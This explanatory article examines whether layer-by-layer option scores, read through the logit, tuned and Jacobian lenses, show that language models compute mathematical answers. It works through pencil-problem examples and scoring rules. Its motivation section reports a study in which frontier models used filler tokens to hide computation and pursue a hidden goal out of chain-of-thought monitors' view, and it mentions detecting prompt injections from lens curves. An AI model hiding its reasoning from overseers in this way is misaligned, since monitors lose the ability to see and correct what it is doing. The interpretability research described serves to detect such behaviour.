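# Layer-by-layer option scoring as evidence of mathematical reasoning in language models

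## What is measured, and what it is taken to show

Layer-by-layer option scoring is a method for examining a language model's intermediate layers as it answers a multiple-choice question. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often thirty or more, and produces a score for each possible next piece of text only at the end. Researchers apply a readout to the intermediate layers, compare the scores of the answer options at each one, and look for the layer where the correct option scores highest. When the question is mathematical, they often take a rise in the correct option's score as a sign that the model is working out the answer at that depth. The scores take little compute and are easy to plot, but it is harder to establish what they show about the calculation, because other things can also raise the correct option's score above the rest.

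### One forward pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer then revises.

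The revision works by addition. A layer has two parts. Attention lets a token position draw on earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Each part computes an update and adds it to what was already there. If h₀ is the starting vector at some position, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer k, then the vector after layer l is

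hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

The residual stream is the vector kept at each position, to which every layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, presents it as a running sum, leaving out some rescaling steps. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. The state at layer 20 may therefore contain both information the model is about to use and leftover information that no later layer will use.

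After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because the log-probability of a longer text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability of −0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90, and one of −3 to about 0.05.

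A forward pass is one run of the model from the input tokens to a set of logits, and it yields one new token. To produce a paragraph, the software repeatedly appends the new token to the input and runs the model again. A written chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, therefore differs in kind from an immediate answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat a forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, but only writing a token and reading it back in allows more sequential steps. When the researchers erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

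Layer-wise option scoring usually examines a model that must answer immediately, in a single pass. This restricts the method to fairly short problems, but it can still be useful. The argument about depth applies to problems whose chain of dependent steps grows with the input, and it does not rule out a model doing two operations in one pass.

### A problem and its curve

In one such problem, a shop sells 7 boxes of 24 pencils and takes back 12 pencils. How many pencils did it sell, net of returns? The options are 144, 156, 168 and 180. The answer is 7 × 24 − 12 = 156.

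Each wrong option matches a specific mistake. Forgetting the returns gives 168, adding them gives 180, and subtracting them twice gives 144. Each is also the right answer to a similar problem. The shop's net sales are 180 pencils with eight boxes, 144 with 24 pencils returned, and 168 with none returned. A system that calculates should therefore switch options as the numbers change.

Researchers score the options in one of two ways. In the lettered format, they list the options in the prompt with labels and compare the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the whole-answer format, they score the text of each option as a continuation of the problem. The number used to rank an option is its option score. At the last layer, this score is computed from the model's output logits. Earlier layers don't produce logits, so researchers use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation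 and unembedding to the residual vector of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*.

The layer-wise accuracy curve shows, for each layer, the share of a few hundred problems like the pencil one on which the correct option has the highest score. With four options, the curve typically starts near 0.25, the accuracy expected from random guessing, and stays there through half the network or more. It then climbs, sometimes within a single layer, and levels off near the accuracy of the model's actual answers.

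Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found curves of this shape in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used the lettered format and 100 questions from each of four datasets. None of the datasets is purely mathematical, although the sample prompt in the paper is a pair of linear equations. On MMLU-Pro, a mixed collection of exam questions, a 36-layer Qwen model's accuracy was 0.23 before layer 25, jumped to 0.58 there, and ended at 0.61. Other curves were less regular. A Llama model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 0.29 to 0.41 and then fell to 0.32 by the final layer, so for some questions its later layers ranked a wrong option above a correct one that had been first.

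### The usual inference

Suppose that on the pencil problem 156 takes the lead at layer 25 and keeps it. The conclusion that the model has by then done the sum rests on four steps:

1. The correct option scores highest at layer l.
2. So the state at layer l carries information that identifies the correct option.
3. So the model represents that option as the answer.
4. So the model has worked out the answer by layer l.

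Many papers draw conclusions about a model's reasoning from its layer-by-layer scores, but few spell out the steps in between. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal read the stable ranking after the jump as "suggesting that the model has completed most of its reasoning by this point". *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used the logit lens to find the earliest layer at which the correct sum of two three-digit numbers ranked first. This was always between layers 23 and 31, and the paper concluded that the decisive arithmetic happens in the network's final stages.

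*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early application to mathematics, compared the log-probabilities of whole answers at each layer of LLaMA 2, Meta's open model of that year. It concluded that the upper layers hold most of the model's "computational power", while even the lowest layers are capable of logical thinking. The claim about logical thinking shows how weakly scores can support claims about abilities. On the paper's four-option test of logical reasoning, the three model sizes scored 20.0, 23.7 and 26.4 per cent at the last layer, while guessing would score 25.

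Getting from the first step to the second mostly requires testing enough problems. A correct lead on one problem means little, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a curve well above chance over many problems requires information that singles out the correct option. The curve doesn't show whether that information came from the quantities in the problem or from something about the options.

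The move to the third step is weaker. Information is decodable if some stated readout can recover it from an internal vector, but the model may never use that information. Barez and colleagues make this point about both the logit lens and the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from internal vectors. The usual remedy is activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal vector with one from another run and measure how the output changes. In the pencil problem, one could run the model on the eight-box version, copy the vector at some layer and position into the seven-box run, and see whether the output moves from 156 to 180. If it does, that vector carried information that the rest of the network uses, though patching has limits of its own.

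The fourth step adds the claims that the model worked out the answer and that it had finished by layer l. A curve cannot establish the first claim, since a remembered answer and a calculated one can both take the lead at layer 25. The second is also uncertain because researchers disagree about what an early rise indicates. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of models that carry out intermediate steps in vectors rather than in text, applied the same lens to a sequential task in which each value depends on the last. It treats a correct value that emerges gradually as a sign of step-by-step updating, and one that becomes readable unusually early as a hint of a shortcut. An early lead for 156 might therefore mean efficient calculation or no calculation at all. Choosing between these readings requires an assumption about how many layers the sum ought to take, which cannot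 be read from the curve.

### What counts as mathematical reasoning

"Reasoning" has too many senses to be tested without a definition. Here it is used in a narrow sense, and mathematical reasoning means computing the answer from the problem's quantities through the relations that the problem states. In the pencil problem, the quantities are 7, 24 and 12, and the relations are that 7 is multiplied by 24 and the 12 returned pencils are subtracted. If the model reasons in this sense, its answer should change to 180 when 7 is changed to 8, or when "takes back" is changed to "sells another", but should stay the same when the pencils are changed to erasers.

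A model that only recalls the answer fails this test. If it had seen the pencil problem and its answer in its training text, it could give 156 at once, but it would still give 156 if the shop sold eight boxes. A model that retrieves the product of 7 and 24, which is 168, and then subtracts 12 does meet the definition. Even people who know that product by heart still have to see that the problem calls for it.

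Approximation uses the quantities in the problem without calculating the exact answer. Rounding 24 up to 25 and 12 down to 10 gives an estimate of 165, which is closest to the wrong option 168. If the options were 16, 156, 1,560 and 15,600, the same estimate would identify the right one. How much a correct choice proves therefore depends on the spacing of the options. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by placing their wrong answers within 20 of the correct one. Yet in one of their printed examples, 2331 + 2693, the correct 5024 is the only option that ends in 4, so adding the last digits is enough. The pencil problem can be solved in a similar way, because 7 times 4 ends in 8, taking away 2 leaves 6, and only 156 ends in 6. This method applies the stated relations only to the last digits, and without the options it would show only that the answer ends in 6. Multiple-choice scoring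 cannot distinguish this borderline case from the full calculation.

An option may score well because of surface cues that do not involve the quantities in the problem. It may be short, be a common string, resemble the question in wording, or carry a letter that the model tends to score highly. The effect of such a cue can persist through every change to the numbers, and this persistence makes it detectable.

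The definition of calculation used here does not require the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that a linear probe could read the answer to simple arithmetic prompts at the last token position from layer 16 onwards, and that the later layers promoted the correct answer through many separate rules of thumb acting together. This counts as calculation to the extent that the combined output follows the operands, including operands new to the model, though some readers will not want to call it that. It does not count for operands that the rules of thumb do not cover.

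The doubt is about whether a curve of option scores can reveal how a forward pass arrived at an answer, not about the ability of current systems. 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in September 2026, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, that AI systems had by then solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions, at least once.

### Why researchers want the inference

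Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, but only if the text contains the reasoning that matters, and it may not. In the experiments reported in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), frontier models used filler tokens, fixed strings unrelated to the question, to do extra computation before answering. With such filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. A readout that showed an answer forming inside the network would be one of the few ways to detect this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the aims of their field, along with extracting knowledge that a model holds but does not express.

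Some results are encouraging. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that access to a model's internal vectors helped reveal whether it had relied on a hint. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) could predict a model's eventual answer partway through its writing, before the model had disclosed it.

The other motive is to avoid unnecessary computation if the answer is already settled. *Reasoning Theater* used its probes to cut chains of thought short, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest removing the layers after the jump, which would take out up to 43.75 per cent of the Llama model. Their results give some reason for caution, since on one science dataset that model scored 0.59 after the jump and 0.74 at the final layer.

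Some of these uses require more of the inference than others. Stopping early requires only that the leading option at layer l is usually the model's final answer, which anyone can check by letting the model finish. It doesn't matter whether the model reached 156 by calculation, memory or luck. A monitor can justifiably report that a model did unspoken arithmetic, or that a written solution was for show because the model had finished the sum before writing the first word, only if the third and fourth steps hold. The final answer cannot confirm either step.

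## How the logit lens reads an intermediate layer

Scoring options at an earlier layer requires an assumption about the layers that are skipped. The logit lens assumes that they add nothing. The assumption used can change the layer at which 156 appears to become the top-scoring option, or hide that it does.

### Setting the later updates to zero

In a model with L layers, the final vector is the vector after layer l plus all later updates:

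h_L = hₗ + (aₗ₊₁ + mₗ₊₁) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The model's logits are W_U · norm(h_L), where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Setting every update after layer l to zero gives

LogitLens(hₗ) = W_U · norm(hₗ)

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist simply tried the logit lens on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and found that the results made sense. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

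A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix with the normalised vector, which is the sum of their component-by-component products. Whether 156 outranks 168 therefore depends only on the vector's component along the difference between their two rows. With four single-token options, three such differences determine the whole ranking, and the rest of the vector, which has thousands of dimensions, has no effect on it. The lens is also of little use where a model splits numbers into digits, because 144, 156, 168 and 180 all begin with the token "1" and get the same score at the first answer position.

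The logit lens need not give meaningful results at an intermediate layer. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could produce exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 even if each layer first rotated its input. The rotations would preserve all the information, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into nonsense. Two features of ordinary training make this less likely. Layers add to the stream, which tends to keep it in the same coordinates unless there is a reason to switch, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the lens often produced nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right general kind, then something close to the final prediction.

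Nothing enforces these tendencies in the middle of the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, while an earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction is useful for the next computation. This basis mismatch can make the lens miss an answer that the vector contains.

### An answer the lens misses

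Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, 156 and 168 are the only options, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding row for 156 is (1, 0) and the row for 168 is (−1, 0), so the logits depend only on the first coordinate.

By layer 20 the model has computed the answer and stored it as a large value in the second coordinate, so that h₂₀ = (−0.5, 3). The lens gives 156 a score of −0.5 and 168 a score of 0.5, so the probability of 156 is about 0.27. A later layer adds the second coordinate to the first. The vector becomes (2.5, 3), the scores become 2.5 and −2.5, and the probability of 156 rises to 0.99. The curve shows the answer only at that later layer, although a linear probe on the second coordinate could have recovered it at layer 20.

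*interpreting GPT* describes a probable case of the logit lens missing information that a layer holds. The prompt used the word "plasma" after the phrase "when people say" and then repeated the phrase in a second sentence, so GPT-2 only had to copy the word. It predicted the word correctly, but the word appeared through the lens only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about this rare word to reproduce it, but in a form that the unembedding could not read. Similarly, in some arithmetic cases, a probe can detect the answer some layers before it appears through the lens.

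The logit lens gave worse results on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the lens's top token was often the current input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. A late rise in a logit-lens curve may therefore mark when the model moves its answer into output coordinates, well after it has finished the calculation.

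### A preference with no answer behind it

The opposite error comes from the normalisation and from the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each component by a learned factor γ and adds a learned vector β. If ĥ is the vector after the first two operations and u is a token's row in the unembedding, the token's logit is

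u · (γ ⊙ ĥ) + u · β

where ⊙ stands for multiplication component by component. The second term contains nothing from the problem. It is the same number for every prompt and at every layer, and it differs from token to token.

In a state with no information about the answer, this constant can decide the ranking. If it is 0.8 for 168 and −0.4 for 156, and the first term favours neither, the lens gives 168 a probability of 0.77. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem because it rescales every vector to about the same size. A weak or irrelevant pattern in an early state therefore reaches the unembedding at full strength. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which has no β, but a component that the residual stream carries in every context can have the same effect.

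Such constants tend to favour common tokens, which are more probable in the absence of other information. The strings 180 and 144 are probably more common than 156, so the lens might score them higher at an early layer of the pencil problem for that reason alone. In the lettered format, the lens might rank "A" first on every problem. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the curve would then sit at exactly 0.25 and look like random guessing, even though the readout is not random. If 32 per cent of the correct answers are "A", the curve would start at 0.32.

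Belrose and colleagues measured how far the lens's average prediction, over a large sample of text, departed from the full model's average prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens underrated the tokens the model predicts by a typical factor of 16 to 32. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. They concluded that the lens's outputs do not behave like a rational agent's beliefs, which should not shift in a direction that an observer can predict in advance. The lens's outputs do shift predictably, because the bias fades in a known direction. A rising option score therefore cannot be read as a belief that strengthens as evidence comes in.

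### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a correction for each layer. The tuned lens replaces hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ before the usual readout:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. The vector bₗ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training goes as follows:

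1. Freeze the model, and start with Aₗ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
2. Run the model on ordinary text, and record the vector at layer l and the final distribution over tokens.
3. Pass the vector through the lens, and measure how far the resulting distribution is from the final one.
4. Adjust Aₗ and bₗ to reduce that distance, and repeat.

In the two-dimensional example, the correct matrix adds the second coordinate to the first, which turns (−0.5, 3) into (2.5, 3) and makes 156 readable at layer 20. On real models, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens at every depth Belrose and colleagues compared, and it was much less biased towards particular tokens.

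A map trained to match the final output will use anything that helps to predict it. Suppose that at layer 10 the vector holds only the number of boxes, and that the model multiplies and subtracts in layers 15 to 25. More boxes usually mean more pencils. If the training text contains enough problems of this kind, the map can learn that association. At layer 10, it may then favour larger options for eight boxes than for seven, and even predict the right answer, although the model has not yet calculated the product.

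Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this worry by training the lens to match the model's own output instead of the true next word, so that training did not reward learning facts that the model lacks. This protects against a lens that solves problems the model cannot, but the lens could still produce the model's answer at an earlier layer than the model does.

Their causal test is stronger evidence. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased each one inside the model, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. So on ordinary text the tuned lens mostly relies on features that the model also uses. But a feature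 can affect the output without yet being the answer, as the number of boxes does.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unwritten intermediate step. As suspected, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output without showing the intermediate step. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant bₗ. Because bₗ is the same for every input, almost none of the improvement at those depths depended on the prompt.

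### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, which asks what the later layers do with a vector instead of what output tends to go with it. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives. Nudge one component of the vector at layer l, let the change pass through the remaining layers, and see how far each component of the final vector moves. The table of all these responses, for very small nudges, is the Jacobian matrix. The lens uses its average:

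Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

JacobianLens(hₗ) = W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here t is the position of the nudge, and t′ runs over that position and all later ones. The average covers positions and a thousand 128-token prompts sampled from text like the model's training data. Once researchers have computed Jₗ, they can apply it to any new prompt. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix turns the formula into the logit lens.

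In the two-dimensional example, a small change to the first coordinate changes only the first coordinate of the final vector, while a small change to the second changes both. The Jacobian is therefore the same matrix that the tuned lens would learn, and it also recovers 156. The two lenses differ when a coordinate correlates with the answer but doesn't affect it. If the second coordinate is large whenever the answer is 156, but no later layer uses it, the tuned lens will still learn to use it, whereas the Jacobian will ignore it because changing it doesn't change the first coordinate of the final vector.

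Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts keeps only what the layers do consistently and loses what they do with a vector on a particular prompt. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) saw this effect in *MicroLens*, which studied Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model from Google. The lens could read a country's name at its own token from the first layer on. At layer 4, however, it ranked words from an antonym task and a translation task only about 200th at their own tokens, and it did worse on words with many meanings. They did not test numbers, which play many roles in text and might be affected in the same way. The lens also scores only single tokens. Barez and colleagues add that it is most informative in the middle of the network, at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

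Where it works, the Jacobian lens can reveal steps that the other lenses miss. Gurnee and colleagues scored the three lenses on how highly they ranked known intermediate concepts in six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six, with a substantial margin over the logit lens on order-of-operations problems, and the tuned lens trailed both. In another test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the readout changed across layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

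This ability makes the Jacobian lens awkward for scoring options. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions that the lens's output indicates only what the model could put into words later, and is not a prediction of the next token. On the pencil problem, 7 × 24 = 168 is both an intermediate result and a wrong option. If a model calculated step by step and the lens tracked the steps accurately, 168 would lead in the middle layers and the correct answer, 156, only afterwards. A layer-wise accuracy curve would count those middle layers as errors. A tuned lens might show 156 in front throughout the same forward pass, which would make the curve look better but give less information about the calculation.

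### A failed replication on GPT-2

An amateur researcher tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared. The researcher measured how high each lens ranked the full model's top token among the roughly 50,000 in the vocabulary. With the Jacobian lens fitted on 150 text sequences, that token's median rank over 60 prompts was 11,184 at the first layer, 4,351 at the fifth and 405 at the ninth, and it reached single figures only at the last. With the logit lens, the same tokens ranked 43rd or better at every layer. On GPT-2 medium, the researcher credited the Jacobian lens with one layer out of 23, but the ranks there were nearly equal, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

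The code seems to have been correct. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced Jₗ, and its derivatives matched the effects of direct perturbation. The small sample is probably not the problem either, since Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens needed only ten prompts to outperform the other lenses on their own tests.

The original paper's appendix reports that the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token on Claude Sonnet 4.5, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature because they did not design the lens to predict the output. The GPT-2 ranks measure that kind of prediction, so they do not contradict the claim about intermediate steps, which the replication never tested. It is harder to dismiss the replication's finding that the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting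 the tokens one to five places further on, since the lens averages over effects on later positions. Part of the failure may come from the beginnings of texts, where models behave oddly. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind.

The attempt was more useful for showing that both lenses favour common tokens. Both end with the same normalisation and unembedding, so both add the constant u · β to each token's score. Across the vocabulary, this constant correlated at about 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting it moved the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, out of 50,000 tokens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success in finding the prediction at that layer therefore came from a term that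 does not depend on the prompt.

In a further experiment, the researcher kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in Jₗ, and the Jacobian lens appeared to do better at 7 of the 11 layers. This result was misleading, because predicting filler tends to give a decent rank in ordinary text, and the lens's top guesses across all 60 prompts consisted of just nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

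Results on larger models have been more favourable. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the comparison of lenses persuasive and prefers the Jacobian lens in practice, partly because it takes little compute. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two lenses on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the city's token, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. At the last token, where option scores are usually taken, the medians were closer, at layer 23 for the Jacobian lens and layer 25 for the logit lens. The newer lens may therefore improve option scoring only slightly.

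### Predicting errors, and moving to other models

A lens that matches the final output more closely is not necessarily more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions. They trained a classifier to predict whether the model's answer was correct, using features from the lens at every layer, such as how spread out the distribution was and where the model's chosen token ranked. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

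| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The logit lens performed slightly better in every comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that shifting and rescaling the vectors adds no predictive information. This is plausible because an affine map can only rearrange information the vectors already contain. The features that mattered most came from the final layer, where the two lenses hardly differ. The classifiers predict whether the model is right, which can be predicted from the model's uncertainty alone, and do not show how it reached its answer.

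The correction did help detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the input. Belrose and colleagues detected them from curves of each answer option's log-probability across the layers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two standard detectors scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measure with the tuned lens, against 0.89 and 0.61 with the logit lens. Such curves can therefore distinguish normal from abnormal processing even if nobody can say what either consists of. The tuned lens does not help with every kind of input, however. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the image tokens of models that also process images, and the tuned lens was worse in three of four models and only 1.8 percentage points better in the fourth.

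Methods built on the logit lens can also fail when applied to a different model. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. It finds the earlier layer whose lens distribution differs most from the final one, then scores each plausible token by its final log-probability minus its log-probability at that earlier layer. Its inventors reported good results on the first generation of LLaMA. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for the original LLaMA 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 for Pythia 6.9B. Even with the best settings for each model, none of the other eight improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

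Da Silva and colleagues looked for the reason in the lens curves. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low for most of the network and then began to climb at the same layer. Subtracting an earlier layer's values did little to separate them, because neither had begun to rise there. A rise in the correct option's score may therefore show only that the model has started to prepare an answer. Any evidence about which answer has to come from the correct option's lead over the others.

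## How options are scored, and how length and frequency enter

The correct option's lead over the others depends partly on how researchers calculate the scores. They choose what the prompt contains and which text to score. If that text has several tokens, they also need a rule for combining its tokens' probabilities. Two reasonable rules can rank different options first, even with the same model and internal vectors.

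### Three answer formats

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the lettered and whole-answer formats with a hybrid of the two. In the whole-answer format, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and does not list the options. The hybrid format lists the options in the prompt without labels and scores their full text.

In the lettered format, every label is normally one token long, so label length cannot affect the ranking. However, the model has to convert its choice into a letter, and it may score some letters higher regardless of content. Listing the options also lets the model use clues in them, such as 156 being the only one that ends in 6. The whole-answer format avoids these problems, but an option's score then depends on its length and how common its wording is. The hybrid format removes the letters, but clues in the list, option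 length and common wording can still affect the scores.

### Four scoring rules

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ the tokens of an option. The summed log-probability is

S = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Length normalisation divides S by the number of tokens, n, or by the number of characters. The prior-corrected score, also called PMI (pointwise mutual information), subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the problem:

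S_prior = S − log P(y₁, …, yₙ without the problem)

In the following invented example, three of these rules each choose a different option.

| Option | Tokens | Log-probability | Log-probability without the problem | Sum | Per-token mean | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | **−2.0** | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 | **−0.8** | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | −3.6 | −9.0 | −3.6 | −1.2 | **5.4** |

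The sum picks A, the most probable string, with a probability of about 0.14. The per-token mean picks B, whose tokens are the easiest to predict on average. The prior-corrected score picks C, because including the problem makes C about 220 times more probable, compared with 7 times for B and 3 times for A. If C is correct, the model gets the question right only under the prior-corrected score.

The per-character mean could agree with any of them, depending on how the options are spelled. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes a close variant that divides by the number of bytes needed to store the option's text. The group's widely used evaluation software reports that score but omits the per-token mean, because the per-token mean changes with how a model splits text into tokens.

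### Competing wordings and common strings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed one version of the prior-corrected score in *Surface Form Competition*. They pointed out that a model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. If "computer" is an option and "PC" is not, any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards "computer", although both are correct. In the pencil problem, 156 competes with "one hundred and fifty-six" and "13 dozen". Their correction reweights each option by its likelihood given the context of the task but not the question.

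The correction also reduces the effect of frequency. If 180 is a more common string than 156, it tends to score higher both with and without the problem, so the subtraction removes much of this advantage. At an intermediate layer, the subtraction also removes the constant u · β that GPT-2's normalisation adds to each token's logit. This constant appears in both terms of the prior-corrected score, so it cancels if researchers calculate both with the lens at the same layer. Subtracting a prior calculated at the final layer would leave some of the earlier layer's bias in place.

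Methods for leaving out the problem differ. Qian and colleagues used an empty context, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, kept the word "Answer:". The score can also favour strings to which the model assigns a low probability. In the table, C wins with a probability of less than 0.03, mostly because its probability without the problem was so low.

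### Why dividing by length can over-correct

Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is a fair correction if each token lowers it by about the same amount. In ordinary text, the first words of a phrase often determine the rest, so the later tokens lower the sum by almost nothing.

Suppose the correct option, "156", is a single token with a log-probability of −1.5, and a wrong option is "168 pencils", with −2.4 for the number and −0.1 for the word. The correct option has the higher sum (−1.5 against −2.5), but the wrong option has the higher mean (−1.25 against −1.5). The word "pencils" is easy to predict after a number in this problem, so adding it raises the wrong option's mean from −2.4 to −1.25 without making 168 any more plausible as an answer.

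Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found on real benchmarks that the summed score tended to penalise longer answers, and that dividing it by length frequently over-corrected, creating a bias towards them. Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates each option's probability from the model's scores and an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It needs no further forward passes and consistently showed less length bias than either the summed or the length-divided score.

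In longer texts, too, later tokens tend to have higher log-probabilities. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that, after the twentieth token of a generated answer, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that log-probability rose steadily through long responses, which gave longer responses a higher average. Answer options are usually much shorter, so these figures indicate the likely direction of the bias but not its size.

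### Numbers have no fixed length

The number of tokens in a number depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenisers give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits. With the widely spaced options 16, 156, 1560 and 15600, the first kind produces two, three, four and five tokens, and the second produces one, one, two and two. A summed score for 15600 therefore includes three more tokens than one for 16 in the first case, but only one more in the second. Two models might have different accuracy curves on the same problems because their tokenisers split numbers differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes how differences between tokenisers cause a similar problem for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

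The original pencil options all have three digits, so their lengths are equal under either scheme. When options mix numbers with words, the two schemes can disagree about which is longer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. For open models, it uses the whole-answer format and the per-token mean to prevent a bias towards short answers such as "(0,0)" over "no stationary points". The coordinates are shorter in characters, at 5 against 20, but a tokeniser that separates digits and punctuation needs five tokens for them and perhaps only three for the phrase. For a model with such a tokeniser, the sum would penalise the coordinates more often. Compared with the sum, per-token normalisation would help the coordinates, while per-character normalisation would help the phrase.

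Outsiders can't get the necessary probabilities from closed models, so Raimondi and colleagues showed those models all three options and asked for a label. The best open model scored 89.4 per cent using probabilities, and the best closed model scored 90.9 per cent using labels. The 1.5-point gap therefore reflects the difference in format as well as between the models.

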